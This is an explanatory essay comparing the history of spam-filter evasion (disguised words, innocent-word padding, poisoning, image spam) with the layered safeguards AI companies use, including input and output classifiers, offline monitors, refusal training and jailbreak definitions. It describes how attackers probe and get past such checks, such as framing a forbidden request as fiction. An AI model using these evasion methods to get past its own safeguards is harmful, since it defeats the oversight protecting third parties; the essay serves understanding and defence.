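# Lessons of the spam filtering arms race for AI content safeguards

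## How spam filters and AI safeguards work

Spam is unwanted e-mail sent in bulk, and a spam filter is a program that picks it out of incoming mail. Companies that run AI models have a related problem, because some users ask for things the company has decided not to provide, such as working malware or help with a biological weapon. Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from providing these things: training the model to refuse, programs that check requests and answers, monitoring, and rules about accounts. Spam filters and AI safeguards both rely heavily on classifiers, which are programs that sort messages into classes, such as spam and legitimate, or harmful and harmless.

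Spam is older than the web. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, e-mailed an announcement of a new machine to users of the ARPANET, the US government network that preceded the internet. As Templeton recounts in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, Thuerk and a colleague worked from a printed directory and tried to reach every address on the west coast. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses, and the rest spilled into the body of the message. The agency that ran the network complained to Thuerk's boss, and the angry reaction probably put off imitators for years. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd* lists the message as the earliest known spam. Commercial spam arrived with the commercial internet in the 1990s. Brunton's 2013 history, *Spam*, ends the pre-commercial era in 1995 and puts the turn to organised crime after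 2003, when filters and new laws pushed spammers towards automated networks of hijacked computers. Spam grew from about 10% of all e-mail in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, although by then filters stopped most of it before anyone saw it.

### The path of an e-mail

A spammer might send an advertisement for counterfeit watches to several million addresses. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a review of the research, estimates that spam can be profitable if one in ten thousand intended recipients, or even fewer, receives it and responds.

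Microsoft describes the route such a message takes through its mail service in *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes*. The sender's computer first opens a connection, and Microsoft's servers check the sender's reputation, which is based on past conduct. The servers reject most spam at this stage because of where it comes from, regardless of its text.

Suppose the watch advertisement gets through, perhaps because it comes from a computer that somebody hijacked last night and that has no bad record yet. A malware scan comes next. An infected message goes into quarantine, a holding area that by default only administrators can open. Then the service applies any rules that the recipient's organisation has written for itself, for example one that alerts a manager to mail from a particular sender. Only after all this does the content filter give the message a score. (Early filters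 computed such scores from the words in the message.)

Microsoft's spam scores run up to 9, and a message that looks clean gets a 1. Microsoft treats a 5 or 6 as spam and 7 to 9 as "high confidence spam". By default, both go to the junk folder, where the recipient can still find them. The service is stricter with phishing, which is mail that impersonates a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. If the filter is highly confident that a message is phishing, it quarantines the message, and the recipient cannot release it. How Microsoft handles a message therefore depends on how much damage it could do as well as how likely it is to be bad.

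Microsoft can remove a message from the mailbox after delivery, and recipients can report mistakes, which helps to train the filter.

Spam filters perform well by most standards. Microsoft aims to catch more than 99% of spam while wrongly blocking fewer than one message in 250,000. Google reports in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail catches more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and stops nearly 10 million spam e-mails a minute. At that volume, missing even 0.1% would let through about 10,000 messages a minute.

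### The path of an AI request

Suppose a user asks an AI model to write code that exploits a flaw in a web browser. The request goes through roughly the same checks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, though the companies differ in the details of how they arrange them. Several of the checks run at the same time.

AI safeguards start with the user's account. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic tries to stop fraudulent sign-ups and can warn users or close their accounts. An account's record can also change how the system treats a new request. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk get refusals on a broader range of cybersecurity questions, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Users with a good record can get exemptions. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*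 (2025) describes a scheme in which Anthropic vets organisations with a legitimate need for sensitive work, then switches off certain classifiers for them.

An input classifier then checks the request itself. On Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two models from 2026, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and stored memory. This means a user can trigger a block with text that somebody else wrote. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the subjects that set off the classifiers: offensive cybersecurity, a large part of biology, a few tasks in AI development, and attempts at distillation (extracting a model's abilities through its answers).

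If the classifier flags the browser request, the system by default passes it to a less capable Claude model and displays a notice about the switch. Like a junk folder, this fallback reduces the harm to an innocent user when the classifier is wrong. However, the weaker model has its own safeguards, which may block the request again. For some other kinds of request, Anthropic can keep the same model and steer its answer by adding instructions that the user doesn't see.

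A request that passes the input check reaches the model, which its developer has trained to refuse forbidden requests. The model produces these refusals itself, without a separate program. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity prompts designed to defeat refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that older models are expected to do badly on a similar test because its prompts come from attacks on those models. OpenAI also runs such tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in normal use.

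An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it, which matters when an innocent-looking question produces a dangerous reply. The system can stop an answer partway through, but Anthropic still charges for the text generated up to that point.

Finally, slower programs review conversations afterwards. Anthropic's offline monitors don't keep users waiting, so the company can give them more computing time, and they perform better than the live classifiers. They cannot intervene before a user reads an answer, but they can count how often forbidden material got through and how often the classifiers blocked harmless requests. Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries together, because an automated influence operation, for example, may look harmless one message at a time.

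A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene from a novel. A universal jailbreak is one that works on most forbidden requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons. Anthropic built its 2025 protections mainly against universal jailbreaks because biosecurity specialists had advised the company that most of the ways a model could help someone towards a weapon involve long projects and repeated questions. A jailbreak that works repeatedly could support such a project from start to finish, while one leaked fact is of little use, especially if it is already in a textbook.

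### Two errors and one threshold

Every classifier makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a legitimate message or request that the filter wrongly blocks. A false negative is a spam message or harmful request that the filter wrongly lets through. (The word "positive" is borrowed from medical testing, where it means that the test found what it was looking for.)

Most filters compute a score for each message and block the message if its score is above a threshold. Cormack writes this condition as *c(m)* > *t*, where *c(m)* is the score of message *m* and *t* is the threshold. The false positive rate is the fraction of legitimate messages that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the fraction of spam messages that it lets through.

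To illustrate what the threshold does, suppose a mailbox receives 1,000 messages, 200 legitimate and 800 spam, and the filter scores each one from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Legitimate messages blocked | False positive rate | Spam let through | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 of 200 | 5% | 8 of 800 | 1% |
| 50 | 2 of 200 | 1% | 40 of 800 | 5% |
| 70 | 0 of 200 | 0% | 160 of 800 | 20% |

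The filter is the same program in every row, so moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Lowering it from 50 to 30 blocks another 32 spam messages, but also another 8 legitimate ones. Raising it from 50 to 70 lets through the last 2 legitimate messages that were being blocked, along with another 120 spam messages.

Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier whose scores separate the two classes better. Researchers measure this separation by plotting the pair of error rates at every possible threshold and taking the area under the resulting curve. The area is the chance that a random spam message scores higher than a random legitimate one. Cormack gives 0.999 or more as typical for spam filters.

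The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. Cormack argues that losing a legitimate e-mail is generally worse than seeing a piece of spam, with viruses and phishing as possible exceptions. The harm also varies by message. A traveller will notice a missing electronic ticket and look for it, but no one will know to look for an unexpected "come home right away" from their spouse.

AI companies, by contrast, have set some of their filters to err toward blocking. Anthropic called the safeguards on Fable 5 "deliberately conservative" at launch and accepted that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. OpenAI reported that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but caused some friction for harmless users. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards. The update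 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), mostly benefiting people with everyday questions about things like lab results and symptoms. Fallbacks include correct blocks, so the 85% doesn't measure the drop in errors.

All of these error rates can be measured only if somebody knows the right answer, which is often in dispute. Cormack cites a study in which Hotmail users misjudged about 3% of their own incoming mail, and remarks that the typical user's working definition of spam is "I know it when I see it". AI companies have the same difficulty with dual-use requests, which are requests for knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher and someone planning harm could ask how a virus enters a cell in exactly the same words. Anthropic's rules for its classifiers used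 three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but also relate to the threats it fears.

### Attackers, victims and operators

In e-mail, the attacker is an outsider who has no relationship with the recipients and does not much care which of them respond. By Cormack's account, most spammers around 1997 were small traders selling their own goods, but within a decade they had been overtaken by organised criminals who committed stock fraud, stole identities and hijacked computers.

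Recipients bear most of the harm. Some lose money, and many more lose time. Unwanted mail also harms mail systems, even when the filter works. During the Sobig virus outbreak of 2003, Cormack's own filter correctly quarantined the infected messages, but they came to more than 5 gigabytes a day, filled the disk and kept legitimate mail from arriving. The filter usually belongs to the mail provider, though it can also run on the recipient's own computer. Either way, it works on the recipient's behalf, so the recipient has good reason to help it.

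At an AI company, the attacker is a user, often a paying one, who wants the forbidden answer and has no reason to report that the filter missed it. Anthropic's 2025 protections were meant to stop individuals or groups with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The victims would mostly be people outside the conversation, such as the targets of a cyberattack or a weapon, although in distillation the victim is the company itself.

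The company that built the model also runs the safeguards, and its legitimate users bear the burden of false positives. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned users that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and some tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Spammers and jailbreakers both adapt to the defenses they face. Spammers open accounts with the large mail providers and send themselves test messages until they find a version that the filter accepts. Jailbreakers also probe safeguards and share what works. Anthropic pays outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks and has hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. It also bills users for certain requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. E-mail providers have been fighting opponents who behave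 like this since the 1990s, and some of the lessons they learned may apply to AI safeguards.

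## Word-based spam filters and disguised words, 1997–2010

Many early spam filters used rules that people wrote by hand, such as one that moved any message containing "FREE!" to a junk folder. In 1997, researchers at Microsoft began working on programs that learn from examples instead. Someone sorts old mail into junk and legitimate, and the program works out which words are typical of each. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) preferred this approach mainly because users had to keep rewriting their rules as junk mail changed, and because a rule could only match or not match, which gave no indication of how confident the filter should be.

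### How a naive Bayes filter works

The program they built is a naive Bayes filter. It uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

*P*(spam | words) = *P*(words | spam) × *P*(spam) / *P*(words)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that a message is spam given the words in it. *P*(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam. *P*(words | spam), the chance that a spam message contains exactly this set of words, is hard to estimate because most messages are combinations that nobody has sent before. A naive Bayes filter avoids this problem by treating the words as independent of each other within each class, so it can multiply the frequencies of the individual words in spam. The assumption is false, since a message that mentions a mortgage is more likely to mention refinancing too. The resulting probabilities are therefore unreliable,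 but the filter still classifies most messages correctly.

Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if its probability of being spam was above 99.9%. If blocking a legitimate message does λ times as much harm as delivering a spam message, the filter should block when the probability is above λ/(1 + λ). A threshold of 99.9% corresponds to a λ of 999.

The researchers tested the filter on 251 messages that had arrived after the ones it learned from. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk but blocked 6.6% of the legitimate mail. They then added about 35 telltale phrases and 20 other clues, such as the type of address the sender used and the time of day (most junk arrived at night). With these, the filter caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail. That last result comes from a small sample, since the whole collection held only 211 legitimate messages.

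The idea became popular four years later through *A Plan for Spam*, an essay by a programmer (Graham, 2002). Graham told an interviewer, Haskins, that the concept wasn't new and that the essay contributed a version that worked well and was easy to build. Before trying statistics, Graham had spent about six months writing rules. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam and wrongly blocked 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages.

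Graham's filter starts by counting words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. Suppose a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones. Its score is

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

The 2 biases the filter in favour of legitimate mail. Scores stay between 0.01 and 0.99, and a word that the filter has never met gets 0.4. When a new message arrives, the filter picks out the fifteen words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

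*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅)]

This is Bayes' theorem with the naive assumption and equal starting odds of spam and legitimate mail. The filter blocks any message that scores above 0.9.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*). A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the message is spam, and a score of 0.95 means 19 to 1. Combining the words' scores means multiplying their odds. The table follows one short spam message through an attack and the filter's response.

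| Scores in the message | Odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| Two spam words, 0.99 and 0.95 | 99 × 19 = 1,881 to 1 | 0.9995 |
| The same, plus three innocent words at 0.05 | 1,881 ÷ 19³ = 0.274 to 1 | 0.215 |
| The same five words after retraining, with the innocent words at 0.4 | 1,881 × (2/3)³ = 557 to 1 | 0.998 |

Each innocent word divides the odds by 19, so three of them are enough to get the message delivered. The trick stops working if recipients mark such messages as spam and the filter recounts its words. For example, if "meeting" occurs 380 times in 4,000 legitimate messages and 40 times in 4,000 spam messages, its score is 0.05. If spammers then use it until it occurs 507 times in the spam, its score rises to 0.4 after the recount. The word then does much less to protect the legitimate messages that contain it.

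On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. It did this well partly because it had learned from one person's mail. Graham wrote a lot about the programming language Lisp, and no spam had ever mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. One spam message that got through happened to contain the names of three programming languages and a friend of his. Graham argued that if every user had a personal filter, spammers would struggle to write a message that got past all of them. But large mail providers often ran one filter for all their users, so spammers had only one filter to get past at each of those providers.

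### Disguised words

Wittel and Wu observed in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that most early tricks targeted the step before the statistical analysis, when the filter splits a message into words. Much e-mail uses HTML, the formatting language of web pages, which allows invisible comments. A spammer could put one in the middle of "free", and the recipient's mail program would display the whole word while the filter found only "fr" and "ee". HTML also lets a sender write a letter as a numeric code, which looks normal on the screen. Spammers also scattered fragments of text across the cells of a table so that they lined up into words when displayed, a trick Graham-Cumming described in *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004). A filter could have undone all this by working out what the page would look like, but that took too much computing for a busy mail server.

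These disguises often made spam easier to detect. In *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003), "Viagra" scored 0.9848 and "V1agra" scored 0.9998, because hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in a legitimate message. Most people's filters would have shown a smaller gap, since Graham's legitimate mail was often about spam and so mentioned Viagra unusually often. A misspelling helps spammers only until the filter learns it. Graham was still catching over 99.7% of spam and thought that filters were winning. But spam aimed specifically at this kind of filter had been arriving for only a couple of months, and spammers had little reason to study one programmer's mail.

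Hotmail, Microsoft's free e-mail service, was a much more attractive target for spammers. Its first learning filter used mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, and Microsoft left the filter unchanged for many months. Words like "sex", "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam during that time. Once such filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add.

Spammers evidently watched which tricks worked and shifted their effort to those. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail contained letters written as numeric codes. This was easy to detect because legitimate senders rarely encode ordinary letters. Microsoft and others began detecting it, and by 2004 the share had fallen to 0%. Breaking up words with comments or other tags was harder to detect because there were so many ways to do it, and its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

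Spammers also combined more tricks in each message. The average rose from 1.33 tricks to 1.73 in about a year, according to notes on a Microsoft talk published by Apache (2004), the foundation behind the free spam filter SpamAssassin. In 2004, 10% of spam was padded with links to respectable sites, a trick Microsoft had not seen in 2003.

In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, the filter developer Zdziarski (2008) complained that machine learning had slid into "a cat and mouse game", even though learning filters were supposed to end this kind of contest by adapting on their own. Zdziarski proposed letting the filter learn how to split up messages as well as how to score the pieces. This addressed the right weakness, because a filter that learns its word scores but relies on a person to define a word can adapt in only one of the two places where spammers attack.

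### Innocent words and test messages

Adding innocent words is a more direct attack on the statistics. Wittel and Wu took a very short spam message advertising spyware removal, added random words to it, and sent 1,000 versions of each length through two free filters. One of these, SpamBayes, could label a message spam, legitimate or unsure. With 50 common English words added, it labelled 984 of the 1,000 versions unsure. With 100 words it accepted 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it accepted all of them. Training SpamBayes on the original message reduced the 943 to 735 but made no difference at 200 words. The other filter, CRM114, let none through. It looks at sequences of words, and a random list of common words produces sequences that people don't write. The experiment used only one spam message, but it shows that padding that completely defeats one filter can fail against another.

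In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both of which they had trained on nearly half a million Hotmail messages. Both filters give each word a weight and add the weights up, but the maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to sort the training mail as accurately as possible.

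Adding random dictionary words to spam did not help it get past filters. So many spammers had already tried this that a random word made a message look slightly more like spam. Common words from news articles or conversation worked, but it usually took over 1,000 of them. The best method that needed no access to the filter was to choose words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam, which anyone can find by counting words in public text collections. With the right collection, 112 words were enough against a naive Bayes filter and 149 against a maximum entropy filter.

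Spammers who sent test messages to their own Hotmail accounts could do much better. Some kept checking those accounts during a mass mailing so that they could change tactics if delivery stopped. Lowd and Meek worked out an efficient way to run such tests. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The message is now just over the threshold. The attacker then adds single dictionary words to it, and any word that gets it accepted is a good one.

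| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the filter | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Search for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate, partly because it gave a few words very large weights. But an attacker who could find those words needed only nine of them to get spam past the filter. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore weak evidence of how well it will block spam from someone who can test it.

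The number of test messages matters too, because tests cost money. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests a reasonable expense for a spammer hoping to deliver 10 million messages, but even 10,000 might be too many to get past a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. They considered making the filter give random wrong answers, but the attacker could repeat each test and average the results, and the extra errors would hurt the filter's users. Having the filter look for lists of unrelated words wouldn't work for long either, since a spammer could find real paragraphs on the web that were full of the right words.

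Providers also looked for messages that resembled known spam. A spammer who found one message that beat the word filter then couldn't simply send it to hundreds of millions of people, because each copy had to differ from the others and still get past the word filter. Spammers responded by randomising their messages, and some moved the text into pictures.

### Retraining on user reports

The only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. In their test, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam when the messages were padded, and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After retraining on 5,000 messages in which the spam carried the added words, with extra weight given to these messages, both filters returned to within about 1.4% of their original performance. However, the simulated spammers kept drawing from the same list of 1,000 words after the filters had learned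 it, whereas real spammers would have looked for new ones. The researchers admitted that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Retraining a filter requires a steady supply of correctly labelled mail. *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*, by Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, describes how Microsoft collected it through a scheme called the Feedback Loop. Every day the system picked one random message from the mail of each of more than 100,000 volunteers and asked them whether it was spam, which produced tens of thousands of labels a day. A filter needs examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and random selection supplied both. Reports from a "report spam" button contain almost no legitimate mail, and they over-represent pornography because people mostly report the messages that offend them.

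Attackers can change a filter that learns from incoming mail by sending it misleading messages, which is known as poisoning. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this on SpamBayes. In their attack, a spammer sends messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, and the filter retrains and learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. It starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder until the annoyed user turns it off, which lets the spammer's advertisements through. Only 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless for most people. But the messages were so large that an operator who checked for size would have noticed them. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

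A more discreet version of the attack targets one expected message. A company competing for a contract could send the customer spam containing its rival's name, products and employees, so that the rival's bid lands in the junk folder. In simulations by Nelson and colleagues, when the attacker sent 300 such messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter misclassified 60% of the targets.

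One proposed defense was to test every message before learning from it. The system trains a small filter with and without the message, and discards the message if it makes the filter clearly worse at sorting known mail. In a small trial, this caught all the messages stuffed with dictionary words and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack, which affects only a future message that isn't available for the test. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier proposal to treat common words as neutral because an attacker can easily guess them. That protects the filter from some poisoning but discards some of the evidence it uses to recognize legitimate mail.

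The attackers in this experiment could not even choose how their mail was labelled, because the victim always marked it as spam. An attacker who could get spam labelled as legitimate would be more dangerous. Microsoft picked its volunteers at random, which should make it harder for a spammer to supply many labels, but Lowd and Meek still listed malicious labelling as a possible cause of errors in the Hotmail data.

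### How fast spam changed

Microsoft found that some filtering techniques worked well on a broad range of stored mail, but that spammers got around them within a week of their deployment at Hotmail. Filters trained on recent spam also did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

In the longest measurement, from 2010, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010 (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*). SpamAssassin uses hundreds of rules, each of which checks for a particular trick and adds to a message's score when it matches. The researchers counted how often each release's new rules matched the spam of each year. Matches peaked around the time of the release and then declined, except for the 2009 release, which was probably too recent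 for spammers to have reacted.

Some tricks nearly vanished once SpamAssassin had a rule for them. Subject lines entirely in capitals, for example, fell from 13% of spam to 1%. Other tricks survived or spread. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% of spam to 5%. In 2010 the newest release performed best on only about 60% of the spam, and an older release did better on the rest. About a fifth of that year's spam belonged to a group that every release, including the one from 2002, caught more than half the time. The researchers suspected that some spammers were using old software or hadn't noticed that their methods no longer worked.

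A decline after a release doesn't prove that the release caused it. Developers write rules against the spam they have just seen, so the rules would match less spam over time even if spammers changed their habits for some other reason. Other filters were also targeting the same tricks. Hotmail provides better evidence that filters drove the changes, because encoded letters declined there while a trick that was harder to detect kept growing. The study also left out SpamAssassin's blacklists of known senders, because nobody could reconstruct their past contents.

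Calais Guerra and colleagues describe a 2004 analysis in which Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly and that its supposed volatility is a myth. Sullivan applied SpamAssassin's rules to 2,500 spam messages and looked for the main patterns of variation among them. A pattern that stayed the same over time captured 70% of the information, and one that changed captured only 16%. This conclusion fits tests at a US government-supported research conference, where researchers ran old and new filters on old and new mail and found that the age of the mail made no material difference to how well the filters worked.

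Both findings can be right because they describe different things. Sullivan had only about 1,000 messages a year over two and a half years, too few to show a change that took a week at one provider. An average over all spam also mostly reflects spammers who send the same thing year after year. The spam that reached Hotmail's inboxes came disproportionately from spammers who did adapt, because the filter had already removed the rest. It remained unclear whether even these spammers were making progress or just rotating through their tricks. Either way, a provider had to keep its old defences when it added new ones. Calais Guerra and colleagues warned that a filter updated only to catch the newest spam may let the old kind back in, and suggested running old and new filters together.

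### Disguised words in modern filters

Modern text filters depend less on exact spelling. RETVec, which Google released in 2023 and uses in Gmail, turns each word into a set of numbers based on its characters instead of looking it up in a fixed list. Google trained it to give a word and its misspellings similar numbers. A filter built on RETVec can therefore recognise "V1agra" as a variant of "Viagra" the first time anyone sends it, whereas Graham's filter would have given the new spelling a spam probability of only 0.4.

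Adding innocent words to spam can still fool a filter. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, turned two language models, GPT-2 and BERT, into spam filters. On mail from the energy company Enron, both sorted almost 99% of messages correctly. Tang and Li then found 11 words that fooled a simpler filter and added them to the spam. Most were names from Enron's own business, much like Graham's "Lisp". When the words came at the start of the message, both models let all of the spam through. When they came after the first sentence, about a third of it got through, and at the end they made little difference.

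Tang and Li attribute the pattern to the way early text influences how a model interprets what follows. A simpler explanation may be that the filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so text at the front could have pushed the spam out of view. The models were also several years old and tiny by current standards, so the 100% figure is not a reliable measure of what a 2026 model would miss.

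Altered spellings have fooled neural filters as well. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) cites an earlier attack that changed a few characters in the most important words and cut accuracy on Enron mail from 99% to 40%. The paper's own tests on six neural filters include paragraphs written by AI. In 2003, Graham wrote that rewriting the sales pitch in ordinary language was the one strategy likely to beat a word filter. He expected few spammers to manage it because their software couldn't do the rewriting, which he said "would take AI."

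## Image spam, 2004–2008

As text filters improved, some spammers began sending their advertisements as pictures of text. Recipients could still read the advertisements, but filters that scored words could not read the words in an image or distinguish it from an ordinary photograph.

### Signatures and character recognition

The trick was public knowledge by January 2003, when it became the first entry in Graham-Cumming's catalogue, the Spammers' Compendium. His *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) recounts what followed. Early messages often linked to a picture on a website, which the recipient's mail program would fetch. Programs such as Outlook Express then began blocking these pictures by default, so spammers attached the picture to the message instead.

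At first every recipient got the same picture. Filter companies computed a short code, called a signature or hash, from each known spam picture and blocked any attachment with the same code. Kaspersky's *Wham, Spam, Thank You Ma'am* (2012), a blog post by the head of an antivirus company, recounts how signatures and sender blacklists quickly defeated these simple pictures.

Changing one pixel changes an image's signature, so spammers wrote programs that gave every copy a slightly different border, background colour or scatter of dots. SC Magazine dates these variations to 2005. Filters then had to analyse what the picture showed.

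Filters can read the text in a picture with optical character recognition (OCR). Developers announced OCR add-ons for SpamAssassin in early 2006. One of them, FuzzyOCR, searched the recovered text for blacklisted words and accepted near matches, because spammers misspelled words in pictures too. *Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) reported that spammers were already putting faint "snow" behind the text, which hardly bothered human readers but confused the software. FuzzyOCR's developers responded by making it remove small specks before reading the picture. Another add-on, ImageInfo, raised a message's spam score without reading the text if the message had a single picture larger than 180,000 pixels, about 600 by 300, or several pictures that together exceeded that size. Edge expected spammers to test their pictures against this rule as well.

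Graham-Cumming recorded several more tricks in 2006. In January, spammers replaced single letters in a text message with tiny pictures of letters. They also cut large pictures into rectangles that the mail program fitted back together, and drew random lines across the text. By August they were using animated pictures that flashed frames of noise for a fraction of a second each and showed the advertisement for up to ten minutes. A filter could defeat this by reading the frame that lasted longest, so spammers split the advertisement's pixels between two transparent frames, neither of which was readable alone. SpamAssassin's OCR add-on soon began merging the frames before reading them.

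OCR was also slow. An administrator writing in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Dealing with images in your spam* thought that running it on all incoming mail would overload most large organisations' servers, and ran it only on messages that other tests had not identified as spam. Google, which had more computing power to spare, used OCR software from its book-scanning project to protect Gmail.

Other developers tried to recognise pictures that looked alike. Spammers generated pictures in batches from a template, so the copies resembled each other even though no two files were identical. Wang, Josephson and colleagues, in *Filtering image spam with near-duplicate detection*, used this resemblance to catch new copies of known spam. Kaspersky's company built a system that removed the noise from a picture, traced the outlines, and recorded the position and amount of any text. It then compared this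 record with a database that about 30 analysts kept up to date around the clock. Checking a picture took 10 to 40 milliseconds.

### The rise and fall in numbers

IronPort, an e-mail security company, found images in 5% of spam in October 2005 and 33% in January 2007 (SC Magazine, 2007). Marshal, a competitor, recorded a peak of 48.9% in the week of 19 December 2006 (Computerworld Australia, *Spammers quick to "captcha" through use of images*). IBM put the share at about 50% in the first quarter of 2007 and almost zero in the second quarter of 2008 (ITBusiness.ca, 2008).

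The companies agreed that image spam rose and fell steeply but disagreed about how much there was. For December 2006, Sophos counted around 35%, while Symantec's count fell from over 45% to 35% during the month. McAfee put the share at 65% by the end of the year. Each company saw a different sample of mail, and the share could vary greatly from day to day. One large provider told a 2006 conference that 20–40% was typical but that some days reached 95%. Following one company's figures over time is therefore safer than comparing companies.

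The most detailed figures on the decline come from Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) and from accounts of the company's later reports in SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down* and Prince's *Spam and the Housing Bust* (2007).

| Month in 2007 | Image spam as a share of all spam | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| January | 52% | Symantec's peak |
| March | 37% | US regulator suspends trading in 35 stocks |
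| April | 27% | |
| May | 16% | Symantec reports spam pictures on photo-hosting sites |
| June | 14.5% | Spammers start using PDF attachments |
| July | 8% | PDF spam grows |
| August | 10% | PDF spam nearly disappears by the end of the month |
| September | 7% | |

### An experiment on disguised pictures

*Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007) measured how much protection OCR gave by testing an OCR add-on both by itself and as part of the whole filter. By default, SpamAssassin blocks a message that scores more than 5 points. The add-on contributed 3 points if it found at least one blacklisted word in an image, which was not enough to block a message alone. The other rules could also block a message that the add-on had missed.

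The researchers took 1,779 real spam messages with pictures, which had arrived in their own mailboxes between July 2006 and February 2007. They replaced the pictures with an advertisement of their own, containing words such as "stock" and "company" that the add-on was looking for. They then disguised the advertisement in three ways copied from real spam:

- random colours in both the letters and the background
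- letters shifted up or down over a background of coloured shapes
- thin lines in the background colour that cut through the letters

The researchers applied each disguise at ten strengths, from 10% to 100%, and set 100% at a level where a person could still read the text. They made a new image for every message at every setting, which produced more than 53,000 test messages.

OCR recognised every undisguised picture. With the disguises at full strength, it recognised about 66% of the pictures with shifted letters and none of those with random colours or cut letters. Random colours were effective even at low strength, but cutting the letters had little effect until the strength passed 80%.

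The whole filter, which also used a naive Bayes word filter and internet lookups such as blacklists, did much better. It caught 75–90% of the messages, depending on the disguise, even when the spammer applied it at full strength. Spammers had hidden the words in the picture, but the filter could still identify many of the messages from the rest of their contents.

Biggio and colleagues then ran the filter on the original messages with the spammers' own pictures, plus 253 messages that had more than one picture.

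| Other checks in use | Spam caught without OCR | Spam caught with OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| Basic rules and internet lookups | 46.2% | 51.4% |
| Basic rules and word filter | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| All of these | 80.8% | 86.8% |

With everything switched on, OCR recognised about a quarter of the spam, but the other checks were already catching most of it. OCR raised the share of spam caught by only 6 percentage points, though that was nearly a third of the spam the filter had been missing.

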